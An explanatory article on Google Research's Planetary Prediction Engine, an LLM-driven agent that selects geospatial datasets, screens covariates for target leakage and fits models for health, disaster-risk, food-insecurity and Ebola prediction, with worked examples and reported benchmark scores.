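# Google's Planetary Prediction Engine: how it works and what its tests show

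## What is the planetary prediction engine, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The planetary prediction engine (PPE) is an experimental AI system from Google Research that builds predictive models about places. A user asks in ordinary language for, say, the rate of high cholesterol in each US neighbourhood, or the districts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Ebola will reach next week. PPE then finds relevant data, assembles them into a table, trains and tests a statistical model on it, and writes a report. It is part of Google Earth AI, the company's family of models, datasets and agents for analysing the Earth and its population.

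Pasumarthi and Shetty (2026) announced the engine in *Planetary prediction engine*, a post on Google Research's blog dated 27 August 2026. They call it an "experimental research capability" and an early-stage research project. The technical paper, *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026), has 29 authors, of whom 26 work at Google Research, two at the Institut National de Recherche Biomédicale (INRB), Congo's national biomedical research institute, and one at the University of Oxford. INRB collaborated on the Ebola work, and the UN World Food Programme contributed data and research support.

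### Why these models take so long to build

Estimates about places matter most when someone has to decide where to send vaccines, mobile clinics or food. Much of the data for these estimates already exists, but it is spread across many archives, in forms that rarely match. One source may report by county and another by postcode. Outbreak reports in Congo are organized by health zone, while satellite measurements cover small squares that follow no administrative boundary. The files also differ in format, the years they cover and how they identify places.

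Pasumarthi and Shetty say the work takes a specialist team weeks. Geoawesome's *Tech for Earth*, a monthly round-up for people who work with maps and satellite data, similarly says that finding the inputs, aligning them, and working out which ones reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict takes longer than the modelling.

### One request, done by hand

One of PPE's test requests is for a model of high cholesterol rates. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already publishes estimates of these rates for census tracts, which are statistical areas roughly the size of a neighbourhood. A researcher can therefore test the model by hiding some of the estimates, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with the published values.

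The quantity to predict, called the target, is the high-cholesterol rate. A human team would begin by looking for covariates, which are measured quantities used to predict the target. Two examples are median age and median household income, which in one tract might be 52 years and $41,000. The team would download candidates from the census and elsewhere, convert them all to tract-level values, and handle missing data. It would also have to exclude inputs too closely tied to the target. For example, the share of residents who take cholesterol-lowering drugs would predict the high-cholesterol rate very well, but it would be useless in a place where nobody had measured either one.

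Embeddings can avoid some of this work. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model produces to summarise a place. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, used embeddings to predict high cholesterol and 20 other health indicators without any hand-collected covariates. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and one tract came out as (0.2, −0.7, 0.5), a second as (0.3, −0.6, 0.5) and a third as (−0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first two tracts are alike in the respects the model has picked up, and the third is different. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. Real embeddings are longer. AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind, describes the land surface with 64 numbers, and Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM) describes an area's population and activity with 330 or more.

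Bell and colleagues then used the tracts in 80% of counties as training data, from which a model learns how the inputs relate to the target. They held back the tracts in the other 20% for a final test. Separate test data are needed because a flexible model can reproduce the target values in its training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly for new tracts.

Their score, and the one that most of PPE's tests use, is R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for:

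R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

If three test tracts have true rates of 25%, 30% and 35%, their average is 30%, and the squared distances from it are 25, 0 and 25, for a total of 50. If a model predicts 28%, 31% and 32%, its errors are 3, 1 and 3, and their squares total 19. R² is then 1 − 19/50 = 0.62, or 62%. A perfect model scores 100%, always predicting the average scores 0%, and a model with larger squared errors than that scores below 0%. Bell and colleagues got an R² of −0.07, or −7%, when they estimated death rates in French regions by averaging over regions in seven other European countries, with more weight on the nearer ones.

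The embedding model combining AlphaEarth and PDFM reached an R² of 0.56 for high cholesterol and a mean of 0.60 across all 21 health indicators. That mean is the baseline for PPE's health test, the score PPE has to beat. The same experiment included an ablation, which measures a component's contribution by removing or adding it. For high cholesterol, AlphaEarth alone scored 0.41 and PDFM alone scored 0.53, so adding AlphaEarth to PDFM raised the R² by 0.03.

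Even with the shortcut, people had to do a lot of work. Bell and colleagues list among their limitations that the combined model needed tuning for each new variable, and that they could improve how they summarise AlphaEarth's ten-metre squares for a whole tract.

### The same request, given to PPE

PPE uses an agent to carry out the procedure. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, together with the software that manages its tools, memory and progress through many steps. A tool is a program that the LLM can call. For instance, the LLM might write a request for median income in every tract in Ohio in 2022. The software runs that query against a database, and the LLM uses the result to choose its next step.

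The LLM in PPE interprets the request and selects the tools. The predictions themselves, such as how many people in a tract have high cholesterol, come from a conventional statistical model that the system fits to the data, much as a human analyst would.

In the cholesterol test, the user writes a prompt of three short sentences, beginning with "Train a spatial regression model for CDC Health indicators", then naming the variable and asking for the R² score. The engine then works in three stages.

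In the first stage, data selection, the system identifies the type of prediction the user wants and takes the geographical unit and period from the user's data. It drafts a list of factors that might be relevant to the target, checks them against published literature, and searches for data on them. For the health indicators, the covariates came from Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics.

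The second stage, dataset curation, joins those covariates to the PDFM and AlphaEarth embeddings, so that each tract's data is in one row. Rules are meant to reject covariates that would reveal the value being predicted.

In the last stage, the system tries several families of statistical model with different settings. It compares them on held-back training data, uses the best one to predict values for the test tracts, and reports the score. Pasumarthi and Shetty say the whole process takes minutes.

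Unlike the 2025 model, PPE automates the work here and also uses more information, because it adds covariates to the embeddings. Any comparison of its score with the 60% baseline therefore reflects both changes.

### Where it came from

Phillips and Matias (2025), in *Google Earth AI*, introduced Earth AI on 30 July 2025 as a collection of models and datasets, with examples such as weather prediction, flood forecasting and wildfire detection. Google announced AlphaEarth on the same day.

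In October 2025, Bell and colleagues published a paper introducing an agent that runs on Gemini, Google's LLM, and answers questions by combining the separate parts. *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which people an approaching storm puts at risk. The agent calls a forecasting model to find the areas that face hurricane-force winds, queries Data Commons for the more populous counties nearby, fetches the official county boundaries, and overlays the two maps. In a demonstration with Hurricane Helene, which struck Florida in September 2024, the agent narrowed the list to four counties.

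In the storm example, the agent also trains a small model from PDFM embeddings and county-level statistics to find the most vulnerable postcodes. Training a model on request was therefore not new in August 2026. In the 2025 agent, it was one tool among many and used ready-made embeddings. It is PPE's sole purpose, and PPE searches for covariates itself, screens them and compares different kinds of model.

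Work on the question-answering agent has continued alongside PPE. Slonim and colleagues published an evaluation of the agent in October 2026. They describe the PPE paper, which covers prediction, as a companion to their own study of open-ended analytical questions.

### Three kinds of prediction

Ma and colleagues test PPE on three kinds of task. The system infers the kind of task from the wording of the request. It does this early because the kind of task determines which data it should fetch.

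Spatial regression means predicting missing values for some places from known values for other places of the same kind. The cholesterol request is one example. In another, the model learns from the social vulnerability scores of about 2,400 US counties and predicts the scores of about 600 others. In practice, the places with missing values would be ones that a survey never reached.

Downscaling means learning from values for large areas and predicting values for the smaller areas inside them. In Nigeria, World Food Programme surveys give representative figures for the share of households with too little to eat in each state, but aid agencies want figures for local government areas. PPE learned from 30 states and produced estimates for all 774 local government areas. This is harder than filling gaps because the training data don't show how hunger varies within a state. A state average of 40%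 could come from two halves at 40% each, or from one at 10% and one at 70%. The model can distinguish these cases only through inputs that vary within the state, such as vegetation or lights at night, and only if those inputs relate to hunger within states as they do between states.

Nowcasting means estimating the present or very near future of an outbreak from late and incomplete reports. Ma and colleagues define the target as the rise in confirmed cases in each health zone over the next seven days, or C(t + 7) − C(t), where C(t) is the number of confirmed cases in the zone on day t. A zone that goes from 12 cases to 17 over those seven days has a target of 5.

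The paper's headline Ebola test involves a slightly different task, predicting which of Congo's uninfected health zones will see their first cases within a week. The researchers present the result under nowcasting, though elsewhere in the paper they treat this as a fourth kind of task, spatial transmission modelling. The score is Recall@10, the share of newly infected zones that were among the ten ranked most at risk. If the virus reaches four new zones in a week and three of them were on that week's list of ten, Recall@10 is 75%.

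### The headline results

The table gives the main scores that Ma and colleagues report. Its disaster scores come from the National Risk Index of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which rates communities' risk from hazards such as floods and tornadoes. The Social Vulnerability Index is a CDC measure that combines poverty, household make-up, minority status, housing and transport.

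| Kind of task | What PPE predicted | Measure | PPE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial regression | 21 health indicators, US census tracts | Mean R² | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Spatial regression | FEMA disaster risk scores, US census tracts | Mean R² | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| Spatial regression | Social Vulnerability Index, US counties | Mean R² | 66.2% | 58.6% in the abstract, 60.3% in the results table |
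| Downscaling | Insufficient food consumption, Nigeria | R² | 66.1% | 31.5% |
| Nowcasting | Health zones newly infected with Ebola, Congo | Recall@10 | 83.3% (15 of 18 zones) | About 73% |

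## Where does it get its data?

PPE takes its covariates from public data collections and from files it finds on the web. It also takes two sets of ready-made embeddings as inputs. Ma and colleagues call the procedure for choosing the covariates Intelligent Data Selection and divide it into six steps.

### From a question to a pile of datasets

PPE first reads the user's own file of known values. For high cholesterol, that file would have one row per census tract, with the tract's code and its rate. PPE works out the size of the areas, the period the values cover and the format of the codes. It needs the format because it later uses the codes to match rows from different sources. US tract codes have 11 digits, and those in Alabama begin with 01. If a program stores them as ordinary numbers, the leading zero disappears and Alabama's rows don't match those from other sources.

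In the second step, the LLM drafts a list of variables that might help, called a Signal Guide. It separates direct signals, which are essential to the subject, from proxy signals, which stand in for them through a well-established causal relationship. For hunger in Nigeria, food prices would be a direct signal, while brightness at night would be a proxy because it indicates how urban and commercial a place is. PPE then checks every signal against published literature and official reports. Ma and colleagues don't report how many signals fail this check, so it is hard to tell how strict it is. Even a variable with a published link to the subject may not improve predictions in a particular country.

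Third, PPE searches three collections run by Google for data on those signals. Data Commons supplies social and economic statistics, along with environmental figures already summarised by area. In the tests on disaster risk, PPE used Data Commons counts of households without a computer, without a car or on food stamps, and of homes built before 1939.

Google Earth Engine holds satellite images and other gridded data, and has the computing power to process them. PPE has to turn the grid cells into values for areas. If a district covers four cells with vegetation scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, PPE puts their average, 0.4, in the district's row. The third collection, Google Maps Platform Insights, gives the density of places such as shops or clinics. Data Commons is free and Earth Engine is free for research, but Google charges for the Maps data. Ma and colleagues also list road maps from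 OpenStreetMap and weather records from Open-Meteo and the US weather agency NOAA among PPE's sources.

In the fourth step, PPE searches the open web for signals that these collections don't cover. It looks for data files mainly on government and UN portals and in academic archives such as Zenodo and Harvard Dataverse, then downloads what it finds and runs automatic checks on it. Pasumarthi and Shetty say this happens "at inference time", after the user has made the request, so no person has approved the files in advance.

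### How it ranks them

In the fifth step, PPE scores each dataset on five criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and ranks the datasets by the total.

| Criterion | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and licence | 5 | 4 for openly licensed data from an established repository; 3 for open government or NGO data; 2 for academic data that require attribution; 0 for a restrictive or unknown licence |
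| Signal alignment | 3 | 4 for exactly the right variable; 3 if it needs a transformation; 2 for a proxy; 0 for a tangential variable |
| Spatio-temporal fit | 2 | Depends on how well the data cover the area and period; Ma and colleagues give no scale |
| Format and quality | 1 | 4 for structured data that are ready to use; 2 for a standard format; 0 for an outdated or malformed file |
| Redundancy | 1 | Depends on whether a higher-scoring source already covers the signal; no scale given |

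Suppose PPE is searching for household income data. A proxy dataset that is openly licensed and comes from an established repository scores 4×5 + 2×3 = 26 points on the two most heavily weighted criteria. A restricted dataset of actual incomes scores 0×5 + 4×3 = 12. If the other three criteria are also scored from 0 to 4, they can add at most 16 points, so the restricted dataset can win only if it gets nearly all of them and the proxy gets almost none.

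A dataset's licence can outweigh its relevance. An open dataset with only a tangential connection to income earns 20 points on the same two criteria, more than the restricted exact match. An academic dataset that contains exactly the right variable but requires attribution earns 22, so it also scores lower than the open proxy. A file with no stated licence gets zero for provenance, even if its publisher would let anyone use it.

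When the data are open, other researchers can download the same files, check the result and publish their own version. Data from an established institution are also more likely to come with documentation. Favouring open data works less well for subjects where the best data are private, such as hospital records or the movements of mobile phones. In the Ebola test, PPE didn't have to find estimates of people's movements from phone records, because they were already in the baseline data to which it added its own selection.

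The rubric also doesn't assess whether a dataset's values are accurate. Its "Format and quality" criterion covers only how easily a program can read the file, so the publisher's reputation has to serve as the evidence of accuracy.

The sixth step merges the retained datasets into one table, with a row for each place or for each place and date. PPE converts map coordinates to standard latitude and longitude and puts dates into one format, such as 2026-06-08. It also records where each dataset came from.

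Some of the variables that Ma and colleagues list for their disaster tests make little sense, which shows why such a record is needed. They list minimum temperatures and the number of days below freezing for earthquake risk, distance to geological fault lines for coastal flooding, and the probability of hail for avalanches. Fault lines would suit earthquakes and freezing days would suit cold waves, which are also among the targets, so the lists have probably ended up next to the wrong hazards. If they haven't, PPE chose variables with no evident link to what it was predicting.

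### What PDFM knows about an area's people

The embeddings come from models that Google trained beforehand. Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*, built the original PDFM for the mainland United States from four kinds of data on each postal code:

- **Searches:** how often people in the area made each of 1,000 common Google searches in July 2022.
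- **Places:** how many places of each of 1,192 types, such as health care facilities, Google Maps showed there in May 2024.
- **Busyness:** how many visits each type of place received over a month in the first half of 2024.
- **Weather and air quality:** average, lowest and highest readings for July 2022, including temperature, rainfall, ozone and fine particles.

They then linked the areas in a network. Two areas are linked if they are postal codes or counties whose centres lie within 100 miles of each other, if one is a county and the other a postal code that overlaps it, or if they have similar search patterns. A graph neural network, a model designed for networks, combines each area's data with that of the areas linked to it and compresses the result into 330 numbers.

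During training, the network reconstructs the original data from those 330 numbers, and its settings are adjusted to reduce the errors. The first 128 numbers are used to reconstruct the searches, the next 128 the places and their busyness, and the last 74 the weather and air quality. This training is self-supervised, meaning that the input data also serve as the answers, so it doesn't require health or income figures. The same embeddings can help to predict many different targets.

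Agarwal and colleagues tested the parts separately on 21 health indicators, holding back 20% of counties. The search numbers alone reached a mean R² of 0.65, the map numbers 0.64, and the weather numbers 0.46. All 330 numbers together reached 0.73, but their score fell to 0.58 when the researchers held back whole states, which left no known values nearby.

Google has since extended PDFM. Bell and colleagues reported in October 2025 that it covered 17 countries and had monthly versions. Nigeria was the only African country, and it had the lowest scores. Its mean R² across four targets (elevation, night lights, population density and tree cover) was 0.63, compared with 0.92 for the United States. Congo was not covered, but PPE used PDFM in the Ebola test, so it must have had a version with wider coverage, which Ma and colleagues don't describe. They give the length of PDFM embeddings as 330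 or 512 numbers. They say only in general terms that embeddings of both lengths capture population density, mobility, economic growth and demographics, and don't explain what the 182 extra numbers add.

### What AlphaEarth knows about the land

Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues trained AlphaEarth on more than three billion observations from sites covering about 1.1% of the Earth's land surface (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025).

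The model takes in a series of images from three satellite programmes. Sentinel-2 and Landsat record visible light and infrared, and Sentinel-1 uses radar, which passes through cloud. The model condenses the series into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land. From those numbers it has to reconstruct the images and predict measurements that were not in its input. These include elevation, vegetation height measured by a laser on the International Space Station, monthly temperature and rainfall, and changes in stored water inferred from satellite measurements of the Earth's gravity. Brown and colleagues also trained the model to match the 64 numbers to text about the same location, from Wikipedia articles and records of species. The numbers therefore have to retain information about terrain, vegetation, climate and buildings.

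The squares of the 64 numbers add up to 1, so each embedding is a direction in 64-dimensional space, and similar pieces of land have embeddings that point in similar directions. Most users treat the 64 numbers as a whole, but *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) cites work that matched individual numbers to particular environmental properties.

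Not all 64 AlphaEarth numbers are useful everywhere. *NeurEO* (2026) found an effective dimensionality below 10 in a small set of embeddings from varied locations in the United Kingdom. The numbers varied together so much that fewer than ten independent ones would have carried most of the information. In a model of a single country, many of the AlphaEarth columns may therefore be near-duplicates, which is a drawback when there are few rows to learn from.

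### How the embeddings enter the table

PDFM has one set of numbers for each administrative area, while AlphaEarth has one for each 10-metre square. A census tract of four square kilometres contains 40,000 such squares, so PPE must summarise their numbers before it can add them to the tract's row. Ma and colleagues don't specify how it does this. The simplest method is to average them, but the average for a tract that is half forest and half housing may resemble neither.

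Once both sets describe the same areas, PPE places them next to the covariates. In Ma and colleagues' notation, the inputs for place *i* are

Xᵢ = [Xᵢ(covariates), Xᵢ(embeddings)]

With the 330-number PDFM and AlphaEarth together, the embeddings add 394 columns.

PPE also divides each embedding by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result keeps the embedding's direction but not its original length. For example, (3, 4) has a length of 5 and (6, 8) has a length of 10, so both become (0.6, 0.8). PPE rescales each column of ordinary covariates separately, but it doesn't do this with embeddings because it would change the angles between them, which show how alike the places are.

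The embeddings are frozen, which means that PPE never retrains the models that produced them. Ma and colleagues think that retraining PDFM and AlphaEarth for each task could improve the predictions but would risk overfitting when there are few examples. AlphaEarth has about 480 million adjustable values, so it could memorise the survey figures from 30 states used in the food test in Nigeria. Freezing also saves a great deal of computing. But if PDFM or AlphaEarth discarded a detail that matters for a particular disease, PPE can't recover it from the embedding, and a covariate would have to supply it.

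### How the embeddings perform in other hands

The WorldPop group at the University of Southampton, which maps populations, has carried out a detailed outside test of PDFM. Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, predicted each area's share of the population in three countries. They compared PDFM with 23 standard covariates, such as night lights, building density and access to roads. Google supplied the embeddings but did not fund the study. In each of 100 rounds, the researchers trained their models on about 70% of the states (or, in the United States, counties) and tested them on the rest. With a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the median R² was as follows:

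| Country | PDFM | 23 standard covariates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.758 | 0.673 |
| Brazil | 0.430 | 0.287 |
| Nigeria | 0.188 | 0.132 |

PDFM did better in all three countries, but neither method did well in Nigeria. Part of the error there may come from the target population figures, which are projections that assume the same growth rate throughout each state.

The advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues combined the US postal areas into counties. In predictions for whole states that the model had not seen, the standard covariates scored 0.754 and PDFM 0.658. Their explanation is that each embedding belongs to the area for which Google made it, and that merging embeddings loses information. Building counts don't have this problem because they can be added up for the new area.

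PPE's tests on health and disaster risk use census tracts, but Ma and colleagues list PDFM embeddings for states, counties, postal areas and cities, so the embeddings have to be converted. Zhang and colleagues tested only a conversion to larger areas, so the loss for tracts could be smaller or greater than the one they found.

The researchers also found that a few well-chosen covariates could match PDFM. Across the three countries combined, PDFM alone had a median R² of 0.504, and all 23 covariates had 0.475. When the researchers added the covariates one at a time, starting with the most informative, the score peaked at 0.534 and then declined. That peak is somewhat inflated because they ranked the covariates by their performance in the same benchmark. Still, it suggests that careful selection, which PPE's first stage does, can matter as much as having embeddings.

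The results also depend on the statistical model. Using PDFM with elastic net, a linear method that PPE also tries, badly distorted the estimated distribution of Brazil's population. The error on that measure was 3.00, compared with 0.65 for the standard covariates. This problem did not occur with the two tree-based methods.

Bell and colleagues list further results from partners, several of them unpublished at the time. CARTO, a mapping software company, predicted liquor sales in Iowa with an R² of 0.666 using PDFM, 0.569 using demographic data and 0.707 using both. When University of Oxford researchers forecast dengue in Brazil 12 months ahead, adding PDFM to Google's forecasting model TimesFM raised the R² from 0.456 to 0.656. When they combined several models, the gain was smaller, from 0.849 to 0.901.

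AlphaEarth has a mixed record as well. In Brown and colleagues' own 15 tests, which included mapping crops and tree types, its errors were on average 24% smaller than the next-best method's when there were up to a few hundred training examples per category. With one example per category, the advantage was 4%. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews outside studies. In one, adding the embeddings reduced prediction errors by 14–23%. In another, on the weight of vegetation in a river basin, simple formulas based on the colours in satellite images did better than AlphaEarth.

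AlphaEarth's released embeddings each summarise a whole year, and the first release covered 2017 to 2024. *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026) points out that they cannot capture changes within a year, and that modelling outbreaks would require monthly or seasonal versions. In PPE's monthly hunger estimates and weekly Ebola forecasts, AlphaEarth can therefore describe a district's general character, but information about month-to-month changes has to come from other data.

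Outsiders can fix such problems only to a limited extent, because Google has released embeddings but not the models. Brown and colleagues published AlphaEarth's yearly layers, their test data and the locations of their training sites. For PDFM, *UrbanFusion* (2025) notes that the code, training data and model weights (the values a model learns in training) were not public. It adds that researchers test PDFM on the same postal codes it was trained on, which makes comparisons uneven with models trained without data from those places.

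AlphaEarth has open alternatives for satellite data. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, released OlmoEarth in November 2025 with its weights, code and training data. Users can run it on images from the months they choose and retrain it on their own examples, but they have to do the computing themselves, whereas AlphaEarth's numbers are ready to download. OlmoEarth could replace only AlphaEarth, because it has nothing like PDFM's data on searches and visits. Ma and colleagues did not try OlmoEarth in PPE. Brown and colleagues found that AlphaEarth did better than two older open models, Prithvi and Clay.

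### The risks of searching the live web

Embeddings stay the same until Google updates them, but the web changes all the time. The most obvious danger is that a file is wrong. A column labelled "income" might be in thousands of dollars one year and in dollars the next, or a table might use district boundaries that a government has since redrawn. An automatic check can easily confirm that a file opens and that its codes match. Confirming that the numbers are what the heading suggests is much harder, and Ma and colleagues don't describe any check for this. An experienced analyst might notice that a district's population had suddenly tripled, but PPE's intended users include people without that experience.

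Publishers also revise their data, which causes a subtler problem in tests that use past events. Suppose PPE makes a forecast from 8 June 2026, one of the starting dates in the Ebola test, but downloads the case file in August. By then, health workers may have added infections from early June that were still unreported on 8 June. The forecast would use information that nobody had at the time, and its score would be too high. The date rule in the Feature Gate, PPE's set of screening rules, applies to the period that the data describe, so a revised file for early June would pass. The only reliable protection is to use a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the forecast.

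Finally, the same request may not give the same result twice. Ma and colleagues set the LLM's temperature to zero to make results more reproducible. At that setting, the LLM always picks the most likely next word instead of choosing partly by chance. The setting doesn't affect the search results, however. If a portal has moved a file or a better one has become available, PPE may assemble a different table, choose a different model and report a different score. The LLM may also change, and Ma and colleagues don't name the ones they used.

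PPE's confidence intervals don't measure how much its scores vary from one data search to another. The interval for the Nigerian food test, for instance, was calculated by repeatedly resampling the 30 states, so it shows how much the score depends on the choice of states. Measuring the effect of the search would require running the whole system several times on different days. A user who needs a repeatable result can save the finished table along with PPE's audit of its sources. Anyone could then refit the models to the same data, even if the original files had disappeared from the web.

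## How does it screen the data and build a model?

Before PPE trains a model on the table it has assembled, it has to remove any columns that reveal the value the model is meant to predict. It then fills in missing values, rescales the columns and compares several kinds of model.

Target leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that reveals the target, which inflates the model's score. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. They found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, and *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) later counted 648 papers in 30 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, every paper Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed that claimed a large advantage for complex models had leakage. Once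 they corrected it, those models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

Holding back test data doesn't expose this kind of error, because the leaking column is in the test data too and inflates the test score as much as the training score. The model fails only when someone uses it somewhere that column doesn't exist.

### The four rules of the Feature Gate

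PPE uses the Feature Gate to protect against leakage. While PPE builds the dataset, its agent checks every candidate covariate against four rules and keeps only those that pass all four.

**A covariate must not be part of the target's formula**, a sub-index used to calculate it, or a direct proxy for it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a housing affordability index, defined as income divided by rent. A model given both income and rent could reproduce the index by division without learning anything about housing, so the gate excludes median rent.

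The covariate and the target must not rely on the same survey data, or on the same model for filling gaps in a survey. If a climate vulnerability score comes from census tables on age and income, those tables can't be used as covariates. When the target relates to population, covariates must also be rates or typical values, such as median income, rather than counts, such as the number of homes. A census counts homes and residents together, so anyone who knows that a district has 2,000 homes can guess that it has about 5,000 people.

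The gate excludes covariates that are downstream effects of the target. For traffic congestion, it excludes the number of delayed deliveries. It allows covariates that are causes of the target, background conditions, or things that share a cause with the target.

This is stricter than necessary to prevent leakage. An effect gives an unfair advantage only if it would be unavailable when someone needs the prediction. For example, a city with delivery records but no traffic sensors could reasonably use delivery delays to estimate congestion.

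A covariate must date from before or during the "target prediction window". This rule works for a model of cholesterol rates in a given year, but as written it is too loose for a forecast, because the window is the week being predicted and data from that week would not yet exist. An Ebola forecast needs a data cutoff on the day PPE makes the forecast.

The gate also depends on the user's prompt. Ma and colleagues say the agent applies the rules after "receiving the mathematical definition of the prediction target in the prompt". Their cholesterol prompt names the variable but doesn't define it, so the agent would have to recall or look up how the CDC produces its estimates.

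Embeddings are harder to screen than covariates. An LLM can recognise "median rent" as part of an affordability index, but the 200th number in a PDFM embedding has no name and mixes many sources. Ma and colleagues describe the gate only for covariates.

### Can an LLM apply them reliably?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that deciding whether an input is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject and can depend heavily on the particular problem. They propose that researchers justify their choices by answering 21 questions in writing. In PPE, an LLM makes these judgements for users who may lack the knowledge to check them.

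The causal rule is the hardest to apply. Poverty, for example, can be both a cause and an effect of poor health, because illness can keep people from work. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying causal direction "remains an open challenge", particularly where influence runs both ways. They don't report how many covariates the gate rejected or compare its decisions with experts'.

The best outside evidence on whether LLMs follow such rules comes from *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents built models to predict, at admission, which patients would die in hospital. The available inputs included some that nobody could know at admission, such as the length of the stay. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each chose inputs of this kind in all ten runs when they had no rule against it. When explicitly told to use only what was known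 at admission, neither did so in any of ten runs.

That is encouraging for PPE, which gives its LLM explicit rules. But in tests a month earlier, two older models failed to follow the same instruction, DeepSeek-chat in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four of ten. The result depends on the model, and Ma and colleagues don't say which one PPE uses. The hospital instruction is also most similar to PPE's date rule, which is much easier to apply than its causal rule.

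Bao and colleagues also tried a check that needs no LLM. It labels each original column by whether its values exist at prediction time. A column calculated from several others passes only if all of them pass, and a column with no recorded origin fails. Renaming a leaking column doesn't let it pass. PPE already records where its data come from, so a similar check could enforce the date rule and catch many shared surveys. It couldn't determine causal direction, because records of where data come from don't include that information.

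### Filling gaps and preparing the columns

Routine data preparation can also cause leakage. For example, filling in missing incomes with an average that includes the test tracts would pass information about them into the training data. PPE can use the average of the training tracts instead. If three training tracts have median incomes of $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, a fourth with no figure gets $50,000. A test tract with no figure also gets $50,000, even if the other test tracts average $90,000.

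PPE applies this rule whether it fills gaps with the mean, the median or the most common value. Before filling any gaps, it discards columns that are missing too large a share of their values, though Ma and colleagues give no cutoff.

This keeps the test fair, but it doesn't make the filled-in values accurate. If surveyors can't reach the districts with the worst fighting, the average of the other districts may be a poor estimate for the ones they missed.

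AI systems that write modelling code don't always keep training and test data apart. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several programs generated by agents, and says that two systems, AIDE and CatDB, tended to repeat leakage errors from code on Kaggle, a site for modelling competitions. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* argues for software that blocks any step that leaks data, because LLMs now write modelling programs faster than people can review them. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether PPE's filling rule is fixed in its software or given to the LLM as an instruction.

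PPE then prepares the ordinary covariates in four ways:

- If a column is heavily skewed, with an absolute skewness above 1, PPE replaces each value x with log(1 + x). Population densities of 9, 99 and 9,999 people per square kilometre become about 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2, so a few cities no longer dwarf everywhere else.
- It clips each column at its 1st and 99th percentiles. Any value above the 99th percentile becomes equal to it.
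- If two columns have a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95, it drops one of them.
- It subtracts the column's average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With an average income of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, a tract at $41,000 gets −0.95.

These are standard steps, but they don't suit every column. The logarithm reduces skew when a few values are unusually high, but makes it worse when a few are unusually low, as with access to electricity in a country where most districts are near 100%. Clipping can erase the difference between a very dense district and the densest one, and that difference might matter in an outbreak.

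PPE doesn't apply these steps to embeddings and only scales each one to a length of 1. AlphaEarth's embeddings for single 10-metre squares already have that length, so the scaling affects only embeddings that PPE has combined from many squares. In a simplified example where forest is (1, 0) and housing is (0, 1), an area that is half of each averages (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, while a uniform area keeps a length of 1. The shorter length indicates a mixed area, and scaling it to 1 removes that information.

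The two treatments also leave the columns on different scales. A typical number in a 330-number embedding of length 1 is about 0.055, whereas a typical covariate is about 1 after scaling. Linear models that penalise large weights therefore tend to favour the covariates, because smaller numbers need larger weights to have the same effect. The difference in scale hardly affects decision trees, which depend only on the order of the values in a column.

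### What training tries to minimise

All three kinds of task use the same basic objective. Let Xᵢ be the inputs for place i, yᵢ its known target value, and f the model, whose adjustable values are θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises

Σᵢ L(f(Xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If the loss is the squared error, predicting 28% for a tract whose true rate is 25% gives a loss of 9, and predicting 31% gives a loss of 36. θ* denotes the chosen values, and the prediction for a new place j is f(Xⱼ; θ*).

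In spatial regression, i indexes the places with known values, and j indexes places of the same kind whose values are unknown. In downscaling, i indexes large areas, such as states, and j indexes the small areas inside them.

The downscaling objective doesn't require the estimates for small areas to match the figure for the larger area that contains them. If a survey finds that 40% of a state's households have too little to eat, the model's local estimates could average 50%. Some downscaling methods force the two figures to match, but Ma and colleagues describe no such step.

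Nowcasting adds time. The target is the rise in a zone's confirmed cases over the next seven days, and training minimises the loss over all zones and all past dates:

Σₜ Σᵢ L(f(Xᵢ(t); θ), Cᵢ(t + 7) − Cᵢ(t))

Each zone therefore appears once for every date. For a forecast made on 8 June, the model can learn from the weeks beginning 18 May, 25 May and 1 June, because their outcomes are known by then. A week later, it could also learn from the week beginning 8 June. Ma and colleagues call this an expanding window.

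### Choosing a model

PPE searches among three broad kinds of model. The simplest are regularised linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Regularisation is a penalty that discourages the model from fitting chance patterns. Apart from constant factors, elastic net minimises

Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α[ρ Σⱼ|bⱼ| + (1 − ρ) Σⱼbⱼ²]

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for place i and bⱼ is the weight on input j. A larger α means a stronger penalty. With ρ = 1 the method is called lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so discards those inputs. With ρ = 0 it is ridge regression, which shrinks the weights but generally keeps them all.

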